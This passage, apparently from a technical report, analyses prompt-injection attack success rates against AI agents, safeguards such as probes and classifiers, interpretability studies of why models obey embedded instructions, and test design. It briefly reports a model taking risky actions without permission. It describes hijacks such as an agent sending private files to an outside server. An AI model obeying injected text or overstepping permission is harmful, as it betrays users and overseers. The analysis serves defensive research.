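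An agent encounters more material on a longer task, and Anthropic points out that every web page it visits could carry an attack. If one page in 1,000 did, an agent would have a 2% chance of encountering at least one attack over 20 pages and an 18% chance over 200. Anthropic's tests leave out most of this effect. The February browser test counted only injections that the model had seen, and the July test used scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. The rates therefore apply only once an agent has encountered an injection, and don't measure how often a user's agent will be hijacked.

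Training may also cover some surfaces better than others. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its training data to check this, but its system card for Opus 4.6 offers indirect evidence. The model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and changing its prompt reduced this in coding but not on a desktop. In desktop tests, it was also more willing than expected to help with harmful requests. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 review internal reports on the new model, and the review suggested that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation without fully extending this to tools. Anthropic called the review "largely fair", but warned that Claude isn't an independent authority on such matters. This evidence shows that good behaviour on one surface doesn't always carry over to another, though none of it concerns injection directly.

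### What repeated attempts show

On the desktop, the success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% for an attacker with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of failing 200 times in a row would be

(1 − 0.178)^200 ≈ 10^−17.

The attacker would then have succeeded in every scenario. The reported percentages match the 14 scenarios described in later cards, so 78.6% means the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. The average success rate per attempt in the 11 must have been about 23%. In each of the other three, a true success rate above 1.5% per attempt would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

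The same calculation works for other models and surfaces. The last two columns of this table compare how many scenarios an attacker would be expected to break if all were equally vulnerable with how many it did break:

| Test, with thinking | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
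| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 200 | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, browser | 29.7% | 10 | 125 of 129 | 71 of 129 |

In every row, the successful attacks are concentrated in fewer scenarios than they would be if every scenario were equally vulnerable. Opus 5 on a desktop is the extreme case, with all of its roughly 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts occurring in one scenario. Its 0.54% rate therefore doesn't mean that each desktop task carries a risk of about one in 200.

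The results are also uncertain because the sets of scenarios are so small. If the 14 desktop scenarios were a random sample of desktop tasks, attacks succeeding in 11 of them would be consistent with anywhere from about 52% to 92% of such tasks being vulnerable.

In a browser, 31.5% of attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, 4.5 times the rate in coding. The gap almost disappears when counting scenarios instead, because attackers broke 63% of the browser scenarios and 58% of the coding ones. But the coding attacker had 20 times as many attempts at each scenario, so comparing scenarios makes coding look worse than it should. In the scenarios that attackers broke, about half the browser attempts succeeded, compared with 12% of the coding attempts, so an attacker would have needed far fewer attempts against the browser agent.

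OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same concentration on the IPI benchmark. According to Anthropic, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every case were equally vulnerable, the 15-attempt rate would have been 38%. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.2% for one attempt to 2.0% for 15, compared with an expected 3%.

Changes to the benchmark also affect these rates. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Opus 5's rates had risen to 0.4% and 4.8%. In the September test, another model could also answer for Opus 5 in some cases, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. Qwen 3.8's September results don't include the desktop scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst, so the two models' overall scores aren't directly comparable.

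### The model's resistance and its safeguards

All the Claude rates above exclude the safeguards Anthropic designed specifically against injection. In many products, separate probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attack then has to get past the probes, the model and the classifier.

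The table gives success rates per attempt, first without safeguards and then with them. The safeguards are only the probes in the coding and desktop tests, but all of auto mode in the browser test.

| Model, with thinking | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
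| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |

With safeguards, the browser goes from Opus 4.8's weakest surface to its strongest. The safeguards make the product much safer there, but they don't make the model better at recognising embedded instructions. A developer who built a browser agent on the same model without them would get a result closer to 31.5%. The probes always run in Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used for the browser test, so the rates without safeguards don't apply to its users.

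The 0% for Opus 5 in a browser means that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, this would still be consistent with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. It is also unclear how auto mode would perform against attacks designed to evade it. Anthropic says the testers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models.

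The probes helped much less on a desktop. They reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by less than a third, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. For Opus 4.6, the safeguards available in February reduced the success rate for one attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%. With 200 attempts, the attacker broke eight of the 14 scenarios, down from 11 without the safeguards.

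A model's resistance to attacks without safeguards can also be a poor guide to its resistance with them. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking and 90.93% against Opus 5. With the probes, those rates fell to 15.76% and 18.21%. The probes caught most of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 but few of those that worked on Sonnet 5. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

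Stricter safeguards can interrupt legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the false alarm rate in real use fell to a fifteenth of what it had been. With thinking turned off, the share of attack attempts that succeeded rose from 0.03% to 0.08%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from one to three out of 389. That increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but an operator would probably notice the drop in false alarms.

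### When another model answers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against dangerous uses in fields such as cybersecurity. When one of its classifiers flags a request as possible hacking, the system can pass the request to Opus 4.8. These classifiers are separate from the injection probes and remained on during the September tests. Requests in tasks labeled Fable 5.1 could therefore have gone to Fable itself, to Opus 4.8, or, if a biology classifier redirected them, to Opus 5.

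This changes how the surfaces compare. Anthropic's figures make it possible to separate the attacks on Fable 5.1's own answers, though the last two totals are approximate:

| Test | Answered by another model | Overall success rate | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.26% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | 56.87% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Desktop | 10% | 0.07% | 1 of about 2,500 |
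| Browser | 16% | 2.64% | 8 of about 920 |

The product was most vulnerable when coding, but no coding attack succeeded when Fable 5.1 itself answered. A safeguard meant to prevent hacking passed some coding requests to Opus 4.8, a less resistant model, and in the stronger test about 89% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. The safeguard therefore made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

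Fable 5.1 might not have a perfect coding record if it had to answer every request itself. The classifier doesn't choose requests at random. An injection that tells an agent to steal data may look like hacking to the classifier, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 could have been the ones with injections that were easiest to resist.

The same switching probably explains why Opus 5's coding rate with thinking rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. In the September test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. It answered none of those sent to Sonnet 5, whose rate with thinking stayed at about 0.3%.

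Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show the effect more clearly because they also share one set of weights. Mythos 5's coding rate was 0.45% in July. Fable 5's was 9.70% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests. Someone who assumed that Fable 5's own weights had produced those answers would have wrongly concluded that one model had two very different levels of resistance.

Opus 4.8 isn't weaker in every test. On the IPI benchmark, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate when another model answered for Fable 5.1 (1 of 1,653) as when Fable 5.1 answered itself (4 of 5,471). The results may differ between tests because of how the attacks are prepared. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models before running it on new ones, so its attacks may fit Opus 4.8 better than Fable 5.1. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks chosen because they worked on many models.

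Anthropic continued to offer one model under two names in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Comparing the two versions on each surface, with the named model answering every request, would show what the weights themselves contribute. Outside testers may find this difficult because Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on.

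## What happens inside the model when it obeys embedded text

Attack success rates measure how often a model obeys embedded text but don't explain why. To investigate why, researchers can record the numbers an open-weight model computes while it reads a document, or change those numbers partway through a run and see whether the model still obeys.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The final activations at the last token of the prompt determine the probabilities for the first word of the answer.

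Park and colleagues used linear probes, a simple kind of classifier, to predict jailbreaks. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one token and layer, and a high total indicates some property, such as the presence of an injected instruction. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not be using that information.

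Researchers test whether a model's activations affect its behavior by changing them. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another at a chosen layer and token, then let the second run continue. If the copied activations come from a run in which the model resisted an embedded instruction, and the second run then stops obeying one, the activations at that point must have some effect on whether the model obeys. Researchers can also push activations along a chosen direction, as in the steering experiments on personas.

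### Text that sounds like the user or the model

Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which source a model attributes a passage to. They put identical copies of neutral web passages inside five kinds of tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained the probes to predict the tag from the model's activations. Because the words were the same in every tag, the probes could learn only how the tags themselves affect the activations. Ordinary conversations wouldn't have worked as training data, because text inside user tags also sounds like a user, and the probes could have learned to detect that style instead of the tag.

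The researchers then applied these role probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They looked at the passages the model had written as its own reasoning:

| Tags around the conversation | Average probability that the passages are reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With user tags around everything, the probe gave these passages only a 2% probability of being user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "has this tag" and "sounds like this role" in the same way, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

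One conversation is weak evidence, but the researchers found a similar pattern in 200 real conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, where injected text appears, the probes still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the tags lowered that probability from 84% to 76% and raised the probability of tool output from 4% to 20%.

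To test whether this confusion affects obedience, Ye and colleagues used an attack that adds text imitating the model's own reasoning, mainly as a jailbreak on 313 harmful requests. Rewording the added text to remove its style but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%, and replacing a single typical two-word phrase cut it to 42%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

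They also tested injection by trying 1,000 times to hijack an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different pieces of text, some of which attributed it to the user. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

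When Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed, the probe's score still predicted the attack's success. In their regression, a 10-point rise in the score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. But their evidence that role confusion causes obedience is indirect, because they never edited the model's activations and the texts also differed in other ways that might have made the attack more persuasive.

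The tags also seem to influence some models more than others. Fisher, a solo alignment researcher, informally tested Claude Opus 5 by giving it the same instruction six times as a tool result and six times as a user message. The model never obeyed it as a tool result and always obeyed it as a user message. Fisher singled this out as the clearest result from tests of many models, so it may exaggerate the effect. Still, it suggests that the findings on four open models don't apply equally to every model.

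### Reading before acting

A role probe can show how a model represents a command, but not at what point that representation affects the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues separated three questions: whether a probe can read the command's role, whether changing the activations changes what the model does, and whether the same change works in other settings.

Their reading test resembles giving a model the library notice with different tasks. They asked the model either to execute a request or to summarise a note, and included the same command, such as a sum to calculate, in both cases. The command was an instruction in the first case and data in the second. Half the commands were in quotation marks. In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training the probe, so that it couldn't succeed by relying on punctuation.

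The probes still distinguished instructions from data with an AUROC of about 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51, close to chance. However, the user's request always determined the text's role, so the probes may have detected that the model had to summarise something rather than a separate judgement about the embedded command.

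For the intervention, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for data from those for instructions, which gave them a "role direction", d. They then took 100 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asked about the weather and the other asked for a sum. The model had to name the right tool for each. In one test, they copied only the part of the activations that lies along d:

h′ = h + [d · (h_D − h)] d.

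Here h is the activations in the run being changed, h_D is the activations in the run being copied from, and d has length 1. In a second test, they copied everything except this part. The table shows how often the model switched to the other tool:

| Layer of Qwen-2.5-7B (out of 28) | Copying the part along d | Copying everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
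| 22 | 98% | 7% |

An edit that had no effect at layer 16 changed most choices at layer 18. Probes could identify a command's role at much earlier layers, and in an easier test they did so perfectly by layer 4.

Both prompts in each pair in this experiment were genuine requests from the user, so the role was the same, yet the part along the "role direction" carried the choice of tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity to this direction and didn't swap role alone. The direction may also reflect what the model is about to do.

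They next tried to make the model obey fewer injections, this time without copying from a second run:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d.

Here μ is the average value of h · d on harmless prompts, and λ is the strength of the edit. If h · d is at or below this average, the edit does nothing. If it is higher, λ = 1 brings it back to the average, and a larger λ pushes it below. With λ = 32 at layer 24, the attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 26.0%, while the score on ordinary tasks fell from 88.3% to 87.0%. This is a useful reduction for such a small loss in ordinary performance, but more than half of the previously successful attacks would still succeed.

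The same edit failed on AgentDojo's tests in the messaging app Slack, where the attack success rate only fell from 34.6% to 33.8%. Yu and colleagues then calculated a new direction by comparing Slack runs in which the attack succeeded with runs in which the agent resisted. Using this direction reduced the rate to 21.2%. But a similar direction taken from Slack barely helped in Workspace, AgentDojo's office tasks, where the rate fell from 31.2% to 30.5%.

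The probe for a command's role depended much less on the setting. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that identified the text's source, such as a tool result or stored memory, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A model may therefore represent a command's role similarly in several settings, even though stopping it from acting on the command takes a different edit in each. Edits can also fail within a single setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, one edit did not reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted to it, which was 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

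### Where an edit can change the outcome

Wen and colleagues looked for the layers where patching can stop a model from obeying. They tested five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly in their customer service scenario, where the attack is in the customer's message. They averaged the activations from runs where a model resisted, then inserted this average into runs where it obeyed, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt.

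In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the edit did little up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from obeying in 92% of cases. In all five models, the edit had no meaningful effect in the first 44% of layers, and its strongest effects came between 63% and 91% of the way through. Yu and colleagues' edits began to work at layer 18 of 28, or 64% of the way through, so the two studies agree fairly well despite using different models and tasks.

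Wen and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would stop Qwen3-4B from obeying by confusing it. They used the prompts that the model resisted in some samples and obeyed in others. Inserting the average activation from resistant runs at layer 24 raised the resistance rate from 57% to 93%, but a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. The increase therefore depended on the content of the edit, not just its size.

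Each layer has two main components, an attention block that gathers information from other tokens and a small network that processes the result. At layer 24, replacing the output of either component alone changed only 21% of the outcomes. Most of the information must have arrived from earlier layers, so layer 24 is better understood as a place where an edit can intercept it than as the place where the outcome is determined.

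Probes could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions at every layer, but the early layers seem to respond to little more than suspicious words. When numbers replaced some of the letters in an attack, a probe at layer 1 caught only 13% of cases, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The layer 24 probe was also better at telling attacks from harmless questions with similar vocabulary, with an AUROC of 0.993 compared with 0.888 at layer 1.

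The location of the effect was more stable than its size. When Wen and colleagues used more varied attacks from two public collections, the peak stayed at layer 24, but the edit stopped only 12% of the successful attacks. For instructions inside retrieved documents, an average from the same set of documents worked at most 43% of the time, no better than random noise. An average from attacks in customers' messages worked in 42 of 44 cases, but that test was separate and much smaller. The evidence is therefore stronger for commands in a user's message than for commands hidden in a document.

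Patching was also much less effective in some other configurations. When Qwen3-4B had thinking on, the best edit stopped only 21% of otherwise successful attacks, even though probes could still detect the attacks. In tests of Mistral-7B as an agent, edits to a single token did no better than random noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that in both cases the model settles on an action gradually, over many tokens, so changing one token has little effect.

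### Recognition and influence

Another way to separate reading from acting is to compare attacks that succeed with attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey did this for five internal signals, including versions of the role probe and of the probe that Dong and colleagues trained to detect exposure to an injection. They used two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and measured how well each signal distinguished attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs. These are the AUROCs:

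| Internal signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting to untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Presence of injected text | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

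The first three signals were better at detecting successful attacks, and the last two were better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the last two measure whether the model recognises an attack, while the others are closer to measuring whether the attack influences the answer. An obvious injection may be easy to recognise and therefore to resist, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise but have more influence.

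The role probe did less well here than Ye and colleagues' results might suggest. Across all attacks, its AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen, the lowest of the five signals, and 0.770 on Gemma, the second highest. But Gupta and Tembey measured how much text inside a user message resembled a system prompt, while Ye and colleagues measured how much text inside a tool result resembled a user's message. Gupta and Tembey also compared attacks with harmless inputs, whereas the rise from 2% to 70% came from comparing attacks with each other.

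The new test was also limited to two models of similar size and one prompt format, with thinking off. The researchers had replaced 53 failed attacks for Qwen and 234 for Gemma with rewritten versions that worked, so differences in wording between successful and failed attacks could explain part of the pattern.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, separated recognition from influence more directly. They trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would obey it. Both use the model's attention at the last token of the prompt, specifically the share that goes to the developer's instructions:

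ρ = A_instructions / (A_instructions + A_data).

Each A is the total attention that one part of the model (an attention head) gives to that text. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and 10% to the data, ρ is 0.75. The probes combine the ρ values from heads throughout the model.

Gupta and Tembey report that the first probe detected injections perfectly on average across six models. It was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. A model's attention therefore contains a good deal of information about whether it will obey before it writes anything, but this differs from the information that an injection is present.

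### Does the mode act after the reading?

These results suggest that a model may interpret embedded text the same way in every mode, and that the mode may change only whether the model treats the text as a command. This would explain why it obeys the same text in some modes and not in others. If so, a model given the library notice would detect the request for a poem whether it was translating, labelling or summarising, and the task would affect only how it responded to the request.

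The studies show that a model can read an embedded instruction without obeying it. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could detect attacks equally well in Qwen3-4B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, but the model obeyed 65% of them before and 28% after. Dong and colleagues also found a strong signal in two models before such training. Since training changes the weights, these results don't show that changing the output mode can have the same effect.

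A defence from Dong and colleagues is better evidence because it does not change the model's weights. When their probe detects an injection, the system makes the model begin its reasoning with a short passage about the risk. On difficult AgentDojo tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The activations already contained information about the injection, and the added passage changed what the model did with it.

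For some settings, the hypothesis has to be true because of how the models work. Temperature affects only the choice of words after the last layer, so it can't change how the model has read the prompt. The order of the prompt can matter too, because in most language models the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the library notice comes before the task, the activations within the notice are identical for all three tasks, and any difference must arise later. If the task comes first, it can affect how the model reads the notice.

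The hypothesis fails in other cases. A model that can't make out small letters in a photograph hasn't read the instruction. Google Translate's Advanced and Classic modes are almost certainly different models, so they may not read the instruction the same way.

The hypothesis is still an inference for tasks such as translation and labelling, because no study seems to have run these probes on one document while changing the output mode. Yu and colleagues came closest when they compared "execute" and "summarise", but they measured whether a probe could tell the two roles apart, not whether changing the task altered obedience to an injection. Qin and colleagues covered four tasks, but they were building a defence, not testing how changing the task affects the way a model reads one document. When Wen and colleagues ran their test with thinking on, probes still detected the attacks, but patching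 became much less effective. That fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that thinking left the command's apparent role unchanged.

A model can recognise that a sentence asks for a poem without treating it as the user's request. The output mode could leave that recognition intact but change who the sentence appears to come from, which would be a form of role confusion. Or it could change only how the model acts on the sentence. Applying a role probe to the sentence in all three tasks would help to distinguish these possibilities. If only the translation run produced a poem, a higher user score in that run would suggest that the task had changed the apparent source. Equal scores would suggest that the difference arose later, in how the model acted on the sentence.

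Patching between the runs would be harder to interpret. Copying all the late activations from the labelling run into the translation run might prevent the poem just by making the model write a label. The tester would have to copy only the part that represents the sentence's role, and Yu and colleagues' results with the weather and the sum show how hard that part is to isolate.

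## What a safety test of one mode can and cannot show

Researchers can't yet tell from a model's activations how it will behave in a mode they haven't tried, so testers have to run the model in that mode and count how often it follows embedded instructions. Each test uses one configuration, and its result applies directly only to that configuration. How far the result extends to other modes depends on how much the model's behaviour changes with its configuration, which researchers have studied longest in ordinary question answering.

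### Variation in ordinary tests

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. A format's performance on one model only weakly predicted its performance on another, so a test with one fixed format can favour a model by accident. *State of What Art?* (2024) studied paraphrased instructions. According to a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), it covered 20 models and 39 tasks, and rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

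Newer models still vary. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three open models 200 school maths problems. The models answered in free text, in JSON because the prompt asked for it, or in JSON because the software allowed nothing else:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
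| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON improved two of the scores. Enforcing it then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* that ChatGPT's score fell from 78.5% to 73.2% when they turned on OpenAI's JSON setting without changing the prompt. A developer who starts enforcing a format after a safety test may therefore change the model's behaviour a little or a lot, and can't tell which from tests of other models.

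In Verma's first attempt at this experiment, a length limit distorted the comparison between modes. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because thinking mode was still on and the limit cut the model off before it reached an answer. An injection test could have the same fault, since an agent that hits its limit before finishing the injected task would look resistant.

Even the program that runs the model can change its test results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared six programs while keeping the weights, prompts and greedy decoding fixed. One small reasoning model solved 78% of a set of maths problems with the best program and 62% with the worst. Its vulnerability to jailbreak prompts also varied by 8.9 points.

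Some studies that seem to compare prompts are comparing different models. In *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each wording of the request to transcribe a phone call. The share of wrong words fell from 29.3% with one wording to 25.3% with another, but this doesn't show how rewording the request affects a model that is already trained.

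Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and found that safety scores also shifted by about 5 to 20 points when a question changed from multiple choice to free text. Gringras attributes this to measurement, not to the models' underlying safety, because the two formats also used different scoring methods. None of these studies measured injection, so they can't show which settings matter most for embedded instructions.

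### Three success rates for one product

Suppose a company sells an assistant with five modes that all use the same weights. The numbers in this example are invented. "Share of use" is each mode's share of all documents with embedded instructions.

| Mode | Share of use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (default) | 60% | 0.5% |
| Chat with thinking | 20% | 1% |
| Translation | 12% | 2% |
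| Labelling | 6% | 1% |
| Browser agent | 2% | 20% |

The default-mode rate is 0.5%. It answers the question of how often an attack works on someone who never changes the settings.

If wᵢ is the share of use of mode i and rᵢ is its success rate, the usage-weighted rate is

Σ wᵢrᵢ = 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.12 × 2% + 0.06 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.2%.

This is the share of attacks that succeed across the whole product. The company needs it to estimate how many incidents to expect. The browser agent handles 2% of the documents but accounts for a third of the successful attacks.

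The worst-mode rate, 20%, is the relevant figure for a developer who builds only a browser agent on this model, and for anyone worried about an attacker who can choose the target. Attackers who learn that the browser agent is weak will aim at it, which changes the weights in the usage-weighted rate. If a fifth of all attacks reached the browser agent and the other modes kept their relative shares, that rate would rise from 1.2% to about 4.7% without any change in the model.

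The plain average of the five rates is 4.9%, but it describes the product as a whole only if all the modes handle equal numbers of attacks. *State of What Art?* similarly recommends averaging accuracy over many prompts to measure a model's robustness, but comparing models on their best prompts when choosing one for a product.

Every successful attack also counts equally in these rates. A hijacked translation of the library notice contains a poem, while a hijacked browser agent might send someone's private files to a stranger. To estimate harm, a company would also have to weight each mode by what an attacker could do with it.

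### What no successes in 200 attempts means

If an attack fails n independent times in a row, the largest success probability p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With no successes in 200 trials, p could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is higher than the usage-weighted rate in the example. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

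Dividing the trials between modes makes each mode's result less certain. If 200 trials were split evenly among five modes and no attack succeeded in one of them, the true success rate in that mode could still be as high as about 7%. If the trials were divided according to use, the browser agent would get only four, and it would resist all four attacks 41% of the time even if the true success rate were 20%. A tester who wants to find the worst mode therefore has to give rare modes a much larger share of the trials than their share of use.

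The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that users will meet. Two hundred attempts at one scenario meet neither condition. Anthropic's results show this, since the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files, derived its 328 test cases from 76 tasks, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling the tasks, which treats cases from the same task as related.

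Testing many scenarios once each can miss failures that are rare in every scenario. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each harmful prompt and found failures at every temperature it tried. It concludes that taking only one to three samples per prompt underestimates the risk.

### Settings that are dangerous only together

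Testers often start from the default configuration and change one setting at a time. This can miss a weakness that appears only when two settings change together. In another invented example, an agent's tool results can arrive as JSON or plain text, and thinking can be off or on:

| Attack success rate | JSON | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off (default) | 1% | 2% |
| Thinking on | 1% | 20% |

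From the default, turning on thinking makes no difference and switching to plain text adds one point. A tester who tried only these changes would expect a rate of about 2% with both. The actual rate is 20%. The size of the interaction is the difference between the actual rate and the expected one:

r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀ = 20 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 18 points.

The first subscript shows whether thinking is on, and the second whether the tool results are plain text.

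The effect of one real setting can also depend on another. Personas hardly affected the AutoDAN attack on Llama-2-7B at temperature 0, but did affect it at higher temperatures. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models filled in several words at once, their accuracy depended much more on tiny changes to the prompt template.

Trying every combination soon requires many tests, since five settings with two values each give 32 configurations. A fractional design tests only a carefully chosen subset, such as the 16 configurations in which an even number of settings differ from the default. These are the default, the ten configurations with two changes and the five with four. Each setting is at its default value in eight of the 16 and changed in the other eight. Within each group of eight, every other setting is at its default in four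 configurations and changed in four, so comparing the two groups isolates the average effect of the setting that differs between them.

The 16 results are also just enough to estimate the overall average, the five separate effects and the ten interactions between pairs. The estimates are accurate only if interactions between three or more settings are small, because their effects are mixed into the estimates. If a weakness appears only with one exact combination of all five settings, there is only an even chance that the 16 tests include that combination.

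A tester who only wants to find weak pairs can use even fewer configurations. Six are enough to include every pair of values for up to ten settings with two options each. A high success rate in one of the six shows a problem, but the tester needs further tests to find out which settings caused it.

Safety tests can also miss combinations of attack characteristics. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections by nine two-way distinctions, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it's related to the user's task. These give 144 possible pairs of categories, and nine existing benchmarks together left about 19 of them (13%) untested. When the researchers varied 40 AgentDojo cases to target particular categories, they found successful attacks that the selected original cases had missed.

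### Attacks developed for another mode

Many testers develop an attack in one mode and then reuse it in others. Let a₁ be the best attack found in mode s₁. In another mode s₂,

ASR(m, a₁, s₂) ≤ maxₐ ASR(m, a, s₂),

because a different attack may work better there. If the reused attack succeeds often, the second mode is certainly weak. If it rarely succeeds, the mode may be resistant, or the attack may simply not suit it.

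CAISI measured how much tailoring an attack to a model can raise its success rate. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings, so attacks don't always need to be adapted to each setting. Park and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in preparing a jailbreak for the persona it would be used against.

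In a much larger test, the best attacks depended heavily on the setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models worked as coding agents, desktop agents or agents with other tools. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

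Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each setting. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list. The attackers had different goals in each setting, which could explain some of the difference between the lists. Still, testing a desktop agent with only the best coding attacks would probably have underestimated the risk.

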